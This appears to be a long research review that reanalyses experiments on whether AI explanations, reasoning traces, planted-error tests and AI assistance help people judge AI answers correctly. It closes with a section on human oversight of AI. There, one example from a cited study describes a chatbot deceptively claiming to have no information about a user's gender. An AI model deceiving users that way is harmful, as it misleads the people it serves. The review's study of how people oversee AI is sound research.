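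Palod and colleagues also write that only two-sided explanations led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more wrong ones than they did with the answer alone. But summaries also did both, to a smaller degree, and so did full traces, though they increased rejection of wrong answers by only 0.2 points.

None of these differences is well established. Each rate rests on about 100 judgments (96 in two of the conditions, to judge from the percentages). Both traces and two-sided explanations raise H − F by about 15 points over the answer-only condition, with a standard error of about 10, so a 95% interval for traces runs from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 34. Even that interval assumes the judgments are independent, although each person made eight of them. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everybody, two with correct answers and two with wrong ones. Half of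 the judgments of wrong answers therefore concern the same two mistakes, and an unusually good or bad argument about one of them could have shifted the results in a whole row of the table.

The results support part of the authors' case. F was lowest with two-sided explanations, although the fall from 54.2% with no explanation to 46.9% means only that people accepted 45 incorrect answers instead of 52, a difference about the size of its standard error. Two-sided explanations also didn't make people more lenient. People accepted 110 of 192 answers both with no explanation and with two-sided explanations, but seven more of the accepted answers were correct with two-sided explanations. Full traces and one-sided explanations both made people more inclined to accept answers, as the more negative values of c show.

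Si and colleagues had found a similar pattern in fact-checking, where arguments for both sides made people somewhat less accurate when ChatGPT was right but improved their accuracy by more when it was wrong. At the rates in the table, two-sided explanations produce more correct verdicts than full traces only if more than half of the answers are wrong. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people would judge about 72% of answers correctly with traces and 66% with two-sided explanations. The two-sided version would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a correct one, which could easily be the case in medicine or structural engineering.

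### Who gained from the arguments against

Before seeing the AI's answer to a problem, participants said whether they knew the answer at once, might work it out with more time, or could not solve it. Palod and colleagues report accuracy and false trust for each reply, and the acceptance rates follow from these percentages and the overall totals.

| What people saw with the answer | Might solve it: H | Might solve it: F | Cannot solve it: H | Cannot solve it: F |
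|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 55% | 55% | 61% |
| One-sided explanation | 72% | 53% | 72% | 65% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61% | 33% | 75% | 61% |
| Summary of the trace | 60% | 58% | 67% | 51% |
| Full trace | 79% | 55% | 70% | 51% |

The low F for two-sided explanations comes almost entirely from people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. With these explanations, they accepted only a third of the wrong answers. When people said they could not solve the problem, they accepted 61% of the wrong answers with two-sided explanations, the same as with no explanation. They did better with the full trace or its summary.

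This makes sense if an argument against an answer helps only readers who can evaluate it. For example, a reader who half remembers how to integrate by parts can check whether a term should be 1 or −1, while a reader who doesn't has no way to choose between two confidently worded arguments. But each percentage in the table is based on 29 to 58 judgments, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this idea, so it needs a separate study.

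In the "cannot solve" group, which was meant to simulate readers who cannot check the answer themselves, verdicts were right 58.9% of the time with traces and 56.7% with two-sided explanations. False trust was 43.9% with traces and 45.9% with two-sided explanations. These gaps slightly favor traces but are far too small to rank the two. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for lay users based on a comparison with summaries, which had slightly higher false trust (48.1%). They don't mention that false trust was lowest with traces.

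People in the answer-only condition also said more often that they knew the answer immediately, in 35 of 192 cases, compared with 13 of 192 in the two-sided condition and 11 of 200 in the trace condition. Everyone answered this question before seeing anything from the AI, so the explanations cannot have caused the difference. People who said they knew the answer made correct judgments 80% of the time without help, so having more of them made the answer-only condition look better.

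Without these cases, H − F is −6 points for the answer alone and +21 for both traces and two-sided explanations, a gain of about 27 points with a standard error of about 11. This is better evidence that explanations of some kind helped people who could not solve the problems. But the split was made after the fact, and part of the gain is due to the answer-only group doing worse than chance.

### When people found the explanation helpful

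People found full traces the least helpful kind of explanation. The published percentages are also enough to calculate separate acceptance rates for explanations people called helpful and those they didn't.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Helpful: H | Helpful: F | Not helpful: H | Not helpful: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 83.0% | 79% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-sided | 72.4% | 73% | 45% | 52% | 50% |
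| Summary of the trace | 64.0% | 83% | 71% | 32% | 18% |
| Full trace | 56.5% | 89% | 84% | 53% | 22% |

When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, including 84% of the wrong ones. This is the strongest evidence for Palod and colleagues' worry that a trace persuades because it resembles how an expert would work. Nearly all of the traces' benefit came from cases where people found them unhelpful. In those cases, people accepted 53% of the correct answers and only 22% of the wrong ones.

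Distrust can explain only part of this result. Palod and colleagues attribute it to unhelpful traces making people distrustful, which happens to help because most of the answers with those traces are wrong. But only about 56% of them were wrong, so someone who rejected them all would have been right 56% of the time, and participants were right 66.7% of the time. They must have noticed something that distinguished the wrong answers from the correct ones, perhaps a trace that repeated itself or switched answers near the end. A summary removes much of that detail, which may be why H − F was 6 points lower with summaries than with full traces, although a gap of that size could easily be chance.

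People who found two-sided explanations helpful separated correct from wrong answers by 27 points, compared with 2 points for people who did not. Of the four kinds of explanation, this one showed the clearest link between finding an explanation helpful and judging answers well.

People gave the ratings after their verdicts, however, so the verdicts may have influenced the ratings. Someone who has just decided an answer is wrong has little reason to call the reasoning behind it helpful. A study that asked for the rating first, or that had other people rate the texts, could separate the ratings from the verdicts.

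### Explanations written to persuade

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how persuasive explanations were in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, whereas Palod and colleagues inferred persuasion from people's responses. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about the individual and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 69% of the time on students and 72 to 76% on incomes.

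A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral style, "a persuasive style" or "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The texts were of similar length and reading difficulty. One of the extreme texts describes a 28-year-old manager "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph" and calls her 28-hour working week a strategic choice. The neutral text about her lists her occupation, education and investment income, but also states that 28 hours is less than full time.

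Each person made 20 decisions, rated their confidence in each one and then learned whether they had been right. Marusich and colleagues had preregistered predictions that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often, lower their accuracy, and weaken the link between their confidence and their accuracy.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| How often people followed the AI | Higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The rise with persuasive ones fell short of significance, and the effect faded with extreme ones |
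| Accuracy | No significant difference between conditions (p = 0.44) |
| Link between confidence and accuracy | No evidence that explanations changed it |

Having an explanation therefore mattered more than how persuasive it was meant to be, and the plainest style had the clearest effect. Marusich and colleagues suggest that people did not find the extreme texts convincing. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that arguments built on persuasion techniques persuaded LLM judges no better than ordinary explanations did. In both studies, most of the persuasive effect seems to come from having a reasonable-sounding explanation.

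An exploratory analysis split the decisions by whether the AI was right. People followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition. But explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions (F) at least as much as agreement with correct ones (H), and sometimes more, so H − F did not improve and may have fallen. Marusich and colleagues give no significance test for this split, so the result is suggestive at best.

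The unchanged accuracy does not rule out small effects in either direction. It is also compatible with explanations that persuade people without helping them tell correct predictions from wrong ones. Suppose explanations raised agreement by 5 points on correct and wrong predictions alike. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, accuracy would rise by 5 × 0.7 − 5 × 0.3, or 2 points, and an experiment of this size would probably miss that.

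Two other exploratory findings count mildly against persuasion. People took longer to decide after reading an extreme explanation, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. A smaller share of people were more accurate than the AI when they saw persuasive (22.5%) or extreme (23.8%) explanations than when they saw only the prediction (30.0%) or neutral explanations (31.2%), though this difference is not statistically significant.

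Explanations could help readers less in this experiment than in the one with exam problems. All the information GPT-4o had about the student or worker was already in the table on the screen, so its explanation could only restate those facts and state which prediction they supported. A physics derivation gives readers steps they could not have produced themselves, and they can spot errors in some of those steps. They could not spot such an error in the paragraph about the manager, because a 28-hour week is consistent with either a high or a low income.

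GPT-4o was no longer current by the time Marusich and colleagues finished collecting data. They gave the same prompts to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found broadly the same differences in persuasive language between the three styles. They did not show the newer texts to anyone, but they expect that people would respond in much the same way.

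## Six reasoning formats tested with planted errors

A reader can reject a wrong answer without finding the error, so in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) also asked people to point to the faulty step. They compared six formats of reasoning, all written by OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Format | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Standard I/O | A reply to the bare question, with no request for reasoning |
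| Zero-shot chain of thought | Plain step-by-step reasoning |
| Self-consistency | Separate attempts at the problem, with the majority answer |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then the steps that carry it out |
| Least-to-Most | A series of smaller questions, answered in order |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template for this type of problem, then its application |

Lim and colleagues began with 140 problems and kept the 27 that GPT-5 solved correctly in all six formats. Nine were school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, nine were logical and symbolic puzzles, and nine were factual questions from HotPotQA, which require combining information from supplied passages.

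For the error-detection test, the researchers used nine of these problems and planted one miscalculation or false premise in each of 42 traces. The six arithmetic and logic problems had a flawed version in every format. The three factual problems had flawed versions only in Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, where the researchers could alter a fact without changing the supplied passages.

Fifty people recruited in university classes each judged one problem in all six formats, in random order. Only some versions contained errors. For each trace, participants picked the step most likely to be wrong, or chose "No error" or "I cannot determine".

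### Why finding the step is harder

One GSM8K problem asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. Suppose a solution converts the 60-inch width to 6 feet instead of 5, and so gives 60 square feet instead of 50. One reader spots the bad conversion. Another wrongly objects to the statement that 20 tiles measure 120 inches. Both readers would be right on a yes-or-no test of whether the solution contains an error, but only the first could correct it.

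Guessing is also less likely to find the faulty step than to give the right yes-or-no verdict. With four steps to choose from, about the average in this experiment, a guess finds the faulty one a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for the verdict.

The same distinction between detecting and locating applies in radiology. *Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) describes experiments in which radiologists saw a mammogram for half a second. They could tell better than chance whether it was abnormal, but did no better than chance when asked to click on the abnormality. Some of the correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses, and some of the wrong clicks may have been near misses. Localization ROC, a measure used in medical imaging, counts a detected lesion only if the observer also locates it (*Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search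 Task*).

The table of results for the six formats counts a reply of "I cannot determine" as reporting an error. The published figures for locating errors exclude those replies, so the fifth column shows the figures recalculated as a share of all flawed traces.

| Format | Correct traces rejected | Planted errors noticed | Right step, if a step was named | Right step, all flawed traces | Votes for most helpful |
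|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard I/O | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 25 of 26 | 60.0% | 58% | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 22 of 24 | 95.5% | 88% | 11 |
| Self-consistency | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 43 of 46 | 73.2% | 65% | 0 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 23 of 24 | 57.1% | 50% | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 24 of 26 | 90.5% | 73% | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 26 of 27 | 52.2% | 44% | 7 |

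People reported an error in 92% to 96% of the flawed traces in every format, so asking only whether those traces contained an error would have shown almost no difference between formats. With Plan-and-Solve, people reported an error in 23 of 24 flawed traces but identified the faulty step in only 12.

Seeing the same problem six times probably made errors easy to notice. A participant who had read one correct version could recognize a different result in the next, whatever its format. That would explain why people noticed nearly every error even in replies to the bare question. The repetition also means we can't tell from this experiment how well a format works for someone who sees only that one.

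### Two false rejections against five

Lim and colleagues stress that people wrongly rejected correct traces far more often with Plan-and-Solve and Least-to-Most than with plain reasoning. There were five false rejections in each of those formats and two with plain reasoning. The 95% interval for the false rejection rate runs from 2% to 24% for plain reasoning and from 9% to 38% for Plan-and-Solve. If the formats were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 42% of the time.

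The difference in locating errors is harder to attribute to chance. People found the right step in 21 of 24 flawed traces with plain reasoning and 12 of 24 with Plan-and-Solve, a difference with a p-value of about 0.01 if the judgments are independent. They are not fully independent, because each of these formats contained only six different planted errors, and one awkward error could mislead several people. For example, a wrong number in Plan-and-Solve might appear in the plan and again in the calculation, and a reader who marked the calculation would be counted as wrong.

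One result also suggests that the errors were not equivalent across formats. Participants who named a step then chose a description of the error. Of those who found the right step, 10 of 21 chose the right description with plain reasoning, but none of 12 did with Plan-and-Solve.

The factual problems complicate comparisons with Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts because only those two formats had factual errors. In the other four, everyone assigned a factual problem saw a correct trace, so the false-rejection rates come from different mixtures of problems. The published tables combine all three kinds of problem.

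### What people preferred

At the end, participants chose the format they had found most helpful for evaluating AI output. Plan-and-Solve received the most votes, 13 of 50 (26%), although people located only half of its planted errors. Plain reasoning received two fewer votes. The result is good evidence that a format's popularity is an unreliable guide to how well people find errors with it, but not that people prefer formats that make errors harder to find.

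Answers to more specific questions were a better guide to which formats helped people find errors. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 people chose Least-to-Most, 10 chose plain reasoning and 5 chose Plan-and-Solve. People had also located the most errors in the top two formats. Plan-and-Solve did best on other questions. For example, 16 people said it made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, compared with 4 for plain reasoning.

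*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which people judged whether the fat content of a meal exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI. One kind of explanation showed photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized. People caught the AI's mistakes better with the photographs, but they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more.

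One reason for such splits is that people can't mark an explanation down for an error they didn't notice. In an experiment in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), people who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 out of 7, about the same as people who read flawless reasoning (3.23). Those who caught the error rated their trust at 1.99.

### Planted errors and a model's own

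Planting errors lets researchers know where each mistake is, but the mistakes may differ from those a model makes on its own. For their planted errors, Lim and colleagues used problems that GPT-5 had solved in every format. A model's own mistakes tend to occur on harder problems, where readers are less able to work out the answer themselves.

How often people notice an error also depends on its type. Park and colleagues had 800 people each read one chain of reasoning about whether the behavior in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. People reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a planted contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the flawless chains, so a missing step raised the rate by about 24 percentage points. When the researchers examined reasoning that six models had written without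 any planted errors, missing steps were the most common flaw. Lim and colleagues planted no missing steps, which suggests that their errors were easier to notice than many natural ones.

Planted errors can also be harder to catch than natural ones. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to check that an AI reviewer missed each one at least once in three tries. People found these bugs harder to catch than ChatGPT's own. But the comparison included only natural bugs that a person had already caught, so it left out the hardest ones.

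Natural errors can also be buried in much longer text. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, annotated 13 naturally flawed traces, each with between 28 and 154 checkable sentences. They built a tool that flags suspect sentences and draws the links between steps. Its detector found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of its flags were right, so users still have to check them. Sixteen users rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many errors the users found, and high ratings are weak evidence that the tool helped them find more.

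### Making the same reasoning interactive

Plain text did much worse in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which kept the reasoning the same and changed how the screen displayed it. The 125 students who remained in the analysis each used one of four interfaces to judge ten solutions to GSM8K problems. One solution was correct, and each of the other nine contained a different type of planted error. Students who called a solution incorrect also had to identify the faulty step.

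| Interface | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text with highlights, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of simplified computer code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each student saw only one correct solution, so calling every solution incorrect would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. An interface could therefore raise accuracy just by making students more suspicious. With only about 30 judgments of correct solutions per interface, the experiment could hardly detect a rise in false rejections. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test would have required 18 solutions per student, which they thought too tiring.

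The improvement in locating errors is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a suspicious reader who guessed would usually pick a step without the error. All three interactive interfaces beat ordinary text on this measure, the diagram by 19 points.

The abstract's claim that people also worked faster is weak. No two interfaces differed significantly in time, and the paper prints the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, location and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The pairwise comparisons for accuracy and location have separate figures, which support the improvements.

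All three interactive versions placed the problem beside the solution, summarized the problem's quantities, and gave each variable a consistent color. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three, and any of these shared features could have produced the gain. In the bathroom problem, a summary that lists the tile size and the number of tiles gives the reader something to check each step against, which helps more than tidier prose would.

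Plain step-by-step reasoning came last here but did best in the experiment by Lim and colleagues. The two results are compatible because Plan-and-Solve and Least-to-Most add plans and sub-questions to read, whereas the interactive displays make the same steps easier to follow. Lim and colleagues also used a different prompt for each format, so the length and wording of the reasoning changed along with its structure.

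### Why LLM judges may respond less to format

Zhu and colleagues cite the interactive-interface experiment as a reason for trying style rewrites, which did little to improve v_bal when LLM judges did the scoring. One likely explanation is that a good display mainly saves people effort, such as scrolling back to the question or remembering what a number stood for. An LLM judge receives the question and the full solution as one text, so it has much less to gain from a clearer layout. The style rewrites also didn't include a diagram, colors or controls for moving between steps.

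The type of verdict probably matters too. v_bal depends on yes-or-no verdicts, and in the experiment by Lim and colleagues, those also varied little between formats. The formats differed greatly only when people had to find the faulty step, which v_bal does not measure.

Style can also change how willing people are to report an error. Park and colleagues varied the wording of their chains and found that people reported errors in 50.4% of those with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. These figures combine flawed and flawless chains, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors whether or not a chain contained one. That shift can look like a large effect in a test where nine solutions in ten are wrong, but it would largely cancel out in v_bal, which weights correct and wrong answers equally.

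Nobody appears to have tested these explanations directly by giving the same reformatted solutions to both people and LLM judges.

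## Agreement with correct AI answers and recovery from wrong ones

In some experiments, people see the AI's answer and then give their own final answer to the question. Researchers score those answers separately for the questions the AI got right and the ones it got wrong. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, use two rates:

- Agreement = questions where the AI was right and the person chose its answer ÷ all questions the AI got right
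- Recovery = questions where the AI was wrong and the person found the right answer ÷ all questions the AI got wrong

Agreement is the same quantity as H. Recovery requires people to reject the wrong answer and then choose the right one. Someone who rejects every wrong answer and then guesses among the other options has a perfect F of zero, but recovers only 33% of the time on questions with four options and 14% on questions with eight. Low recovery can therefore mean that people believed the AI, or that they doubted it but could not solve the problem.

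Someone who always copies the AI has 100% agreement and 0% recovery. A person's overall accuracy is the average of the two rates, weighted by the shares of questions the AI got right and wrong, so it can rise even when recovery falls. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made diagnoses with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by about 3 points, even though the students did worse on the cases where a second opinion mattered most.

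### Shape puzzles and law-school questions

Cohen and colleagues tested explanations on RAVEN puzzles and LSAT questions. RAVEN puzzles resemble those in IQ tests. Each shows a three-by-three grid of shapes with one panel missing, which the solver picks from eight options. The LSAT questions had four options.

In the first RAVEN experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's prediction, and after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap marking the parts of the picture that had most influenced an image-recognition network. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the prediction, then fell to 48.8% with the explanation. Confidence barely changed with the prediction but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 with the explanation. The "persuasion paradox" in the paper's title refers to this rise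 in confidence without a gain in accuracy.

The effect looks milder when the decisions are split by whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, people were right in 33 of 98 cases both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, people were right in 70 of 108 cases before the explanation and 67 after it. The explanations made people more confident but otherwise had very little effect, at least in this small sample.

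The next two experiments gave each person only one kind of help, with 20 people per group. Everyone answered ten hard questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. In this table, a dash means that the paper gives the rate only in a chart or did not test that kind of help on that task.

| Shown with the prediction | RAVEN: agreement | RAVEN: recovery | RAVEN: accuracy | LSAT: agreement | LSAT: recovery | LSAT: accuracy |
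|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 53.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LLM explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | – | – | – | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Heatmap | – | – | 55.0% | – | – | – |
| Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

A further group solved the RAVEN puzzles without any AI and got 24.6% right.

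On the LSAT, LLM explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points, 16 from accepting more correct answers and 8 from recovering from wrong ones more often. The group shown these explanations was the only LSAT group to do better than the AI's own 60%. On RAVEN, the group shown LLM explanations had the lowest recovery. People did best there when they saw the probabilities, which brought them about level with the AI.

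### How solid is the RAVEN result?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that explanations on RAVEN substantially reduced people's ability to recover from the AI's errors. Recovery rates were 16.2% (13 of 80) with explanations and 37.5% (30 of 80) with probabilities. The gap looks large, but the first version of the paper prints the same test result for recovery as for accuracy (H = 50.55, p < .001), which is probably a copying mistake. An August 2026 revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, reports p = .055 for recovery. That test covers all four groups that saw a prediction, so it does not isolate the difference between explanations and probabilities.

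A bigger problem is that the two groups saw different mistakes. The explanation group saw predictions by Claude, and the probability group saw predictions by DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. The researchers selected ten puzzles separately for each group to get six right predictions and four wrong ones. Claude's four errors may have been on harder puzzles. The recovery rate of 16.2% is also close to the 14% that people would get by rejecting every wrong answer and guessing, so it is not enough on its own to conclude that the explanations persuaded anyone.

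Probabilities also show readers the next most likely answer, which explanations of a single answer do not. If the AI gives 41% to one panel and 38% to another, a reader who doubts the first knows to try the second. This could raise recovery without making readers better at spotting errors.

The paper's best RAVEN result, 69.5%, comes from a rule the researchers applied afterwards to the probability group's answers. The rule keeps the AI's answer if its top option leads the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise uses the person's answer. Agreement rises from 75.8% to 95.0%, while recovery falls from 37.5% to 31.2%. The rule helps mainly by undoing people's overrides of correct AI answers.

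The LSAT result has statistical problems too. The paper again reports the same test result for accuracy and recovery (H = 22.30). By direct count, people recovered in 38 of 80 cases with LLM explanations and 22 of 80 with the prediction alone. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for this 20-point difference would run from about 5 to 35 points. But all 80 judgments in a group concern the same four wrong answers, so the uncertainty is larger than that.

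The benefit also depends on the AI being wrong fairly often. If people kept the same agreement and recovery rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 85% and would do better by copying its answers. The 40% error rate here comes from the choice of questions and is not normal for current models on this exam. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a model answering every question correctly.

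Cohen and colleagues' participants gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust to the probabilities on RAVEN and to the LLM explanations on the LSAT, and in both cases the best-rated help also produced the most accurate answers. These results hardly support the paper's conclusion that ratings of trust and clarity are poor predictors of performance. The evidence that people's impressions differ from their performance is the rise in confidence in the three-stage experiment.

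### What makes an explanation checkable

Cohen and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the form of the problem. LSAT questions and their explanations are both text, but a RAVEN puzzle is made of shapes, so a reader has to turn the written explanation back into a picture while holding the grid in mind.

This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer. Suppose a reader must choose the option that most weakens an LSAT argument that higher parking fees reduced traffic in a city. The explanation for choosing option B is that it offers another cause, a new train line. The reader can check whether option B mentions a train line and whether the line opened at the right time. For a RAVEN puzzle, the explanation might be that each row gains one triangle while the shading gets darker. To check this, the reader must count triangles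 across the grid, compare the shades and apply both rules to eight options, which more or less amounts to solving the puzzle.

The RAVEN explanations may also have been worse. Claude had trouble counting shapes in some of the puzzles, so the researchers added the counts to its prompt.

The explanations also differed between the tasks. ChatGPT-5 wrote the LSAT explanations and was prompted to give a sentence or two on each of the four options and how it related to the question. For RAVEN, Claude was prompted to explain only the logic behind the best option. A reader who doubts the AI's answer to an LSAT question can therefore find something about the right answer in the same explanation, which can help them choose it. Recovery could then be higher on the LSAT even if people were no better at noticing that the AI was wrong.

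This might also explain why ChatGPT-5's explanations did better than the experts'. The expert texts came from an LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who wrote each one to argue for a single option, whether or not it was correct. In that experiment, such arguments made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Here, people recovered slightly more often with them than with the prediction alone (29 cases versus 22).

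Another experiment suggests that verbal explanations don't necessarily help, even with verbal problems. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten LSAT-style problems with an AI that was right on five of them. People who saw a summary of GPT-5's reasoning and its answer trusted the AI more than people who saw only the answer, but they solved no more problems. A third group read full reasoning traces and did worse than the answer-only group. The length of the traces may not be the cause, because they came from a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and participants had to press a button to see its final answer.

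A summary of how the model reached its answer gives only one line of reasoning, while notes on every option let the reader compare them. This could be why Cohen's explanations helped and Fernandes's did not. It would be easy to test by giving people the same LSAT questions and wrong answers, with an explanation of either the chosen option or all four.

### Assistance that removed people's corrections

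In October 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues) measured the same two things in a much larger study, using tasks closer to the work of supervising AI. In total, 416 paid raters made 35,613 judgments on 3,957 questions from eight sets. Raters decided, for example, whether a chatbot's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it, and which of several statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each question in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the answer of a "committee".

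Shi and colleagues then compare the committee with a model that answered the same questions by itself:

- q_1 = the committee's accuracy on questions the model got right
- q_0 = the committee's accuracy on questions the model got wrong

q_0 corresponds to recovery, with one useful difference. Because the model's answers are fixed in advance, q_0 exists even for people who never saw any AI output. Their score shows how many of the model's errors people would have corrected if left alone.

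The first kind of assistance, called *Top-N*, gave raters up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in each. Shi and colleagues hoped that seeing alternatives would help people notice when the model's top-ranked answer was wrong.

The second, *iterative subtask delegation*, used Gemini 3 Flash to split the question into smaller ones. Gemini answered each part several times and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. When confidence was high, the rater saw the answer already filled in and could edit it. The rater answered the remaining parts, and Gemini either split the unresolved ones further or combined the answers into a final answer for the rater to review.

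The rows for questions the model got right are calculated from the study's other figures.

| Committee accuracy | No assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate answers from Sonnet** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet right (q_1) | about 76% | about 84% |
| Sonnet wrong (q_0) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Subtasks from Gemini** | | |
| All questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini right (q_1) | about 78% | about 89% |
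| Gemini wrong (q_0) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With the candidate answers, committees corrected about 220 fewer of Sonnet's errors but got about 190 more of the other questions right, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Individual raters showed the same pattern, so it is not an effect of voting. Averaged over the eight sets, a single rater's accuracy fell by 12.6 points where Sonnet was wrong and rose by 10.7 points where it was right.

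The lost corrections matter because a developer who already has the model's answer gains nothing from a person who repeats it. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and unassisted committees were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would score 78.0%. When committees had candidate answers, that 12.7% fell to about 7%. In practice, the rules Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between person and model did slightly worse on average than always using whichever was better overall.

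### Why people missed the right candidate

Raters often saw the right answer among the candidates. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, only 11% of the responses that picked a candidate picked the right one. The figure was 16% on a task of choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

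One example suggests how the wording of the rationales can reveal the model's preference even without a ranking. A chatbot answers a question about a user's risk of eating disorders in a way that assumes the user is male. Asked about the user's gender, it replies that it has no information. The correct label in the answer key is "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. Sonnet's rationale for "not deceptive" included a flat statement that the reply was truthful, while its rationale for "deceptive" began "one could argue". Two of the three assisted raters chose "not deceptive". Shi and colleagues picked this case because the effect was so large, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

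Subtasks also went wrong in other ways. On the questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, which left raters with little to do but approve them. On one factual question, the three raters had to identify a Danish film director from the birth years of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the raters saw only the parts. Each started from a different filled-in fact and arrived at a different wrong director.

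Assistance could also make people more lenient. When judging the household robot's tasks, unassisted committees correctly refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while those given candidate answers refused 81.2% and those given subtasks refused 84.9%. Accuracy on safe plans rose with assistance.

### What the comparison can and cannot separate

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They collected the conditions as separate online studies and have no record of random assignment, so each condition may have drawn different sorts of people. Some groups were also small, with only 11 people judging the robot tasks without assistance, compared with 43 judging them with subtasks. Sonnet supplied all of the candidates and Gemini all of the subtasks, so the results cannot show which of the two methods is better.

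"Model wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when working alone, not to the advice on the rater's screen. On two of the eight sets, which hold 39% of the questions, the model could search the web when it worked alone but not when it assisted. One of these sets, FACTS, consists of questions that call for a web search. Candidate answers lowered committee accuracy on FACTS by 26.3 points, and bad candidates are a more likely cause than persuasive rationales.

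Candidate answers with rationales also differ from a single answer with a justification. The reader has to choose between competing arguments, as with the two-sided explanations that Palod and Si tested. The study had no group that saw the candidates without their rationales, so the drop in q_0 could come entirely from seeing the model's answers, and the rationales might have added nothing or even helped a little. Cohen's experiments are much smaller, but they include a group that saw only the prediction.

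### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

Developers might instead keep the explanation and add something that makes people more careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three such additions with 400 people. Each person answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the LSAT questions, the advice was wrong half the time. The analysis leaves out cases where a person's first answer matched the advice.

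The first addition was a sentence reminding people to verify the information. The second highlighted the words the model had given a low probability. In the third, the advice gave reasons for an answer without naming it.

| LSAT advice | Followed correct advice | Did not follow wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
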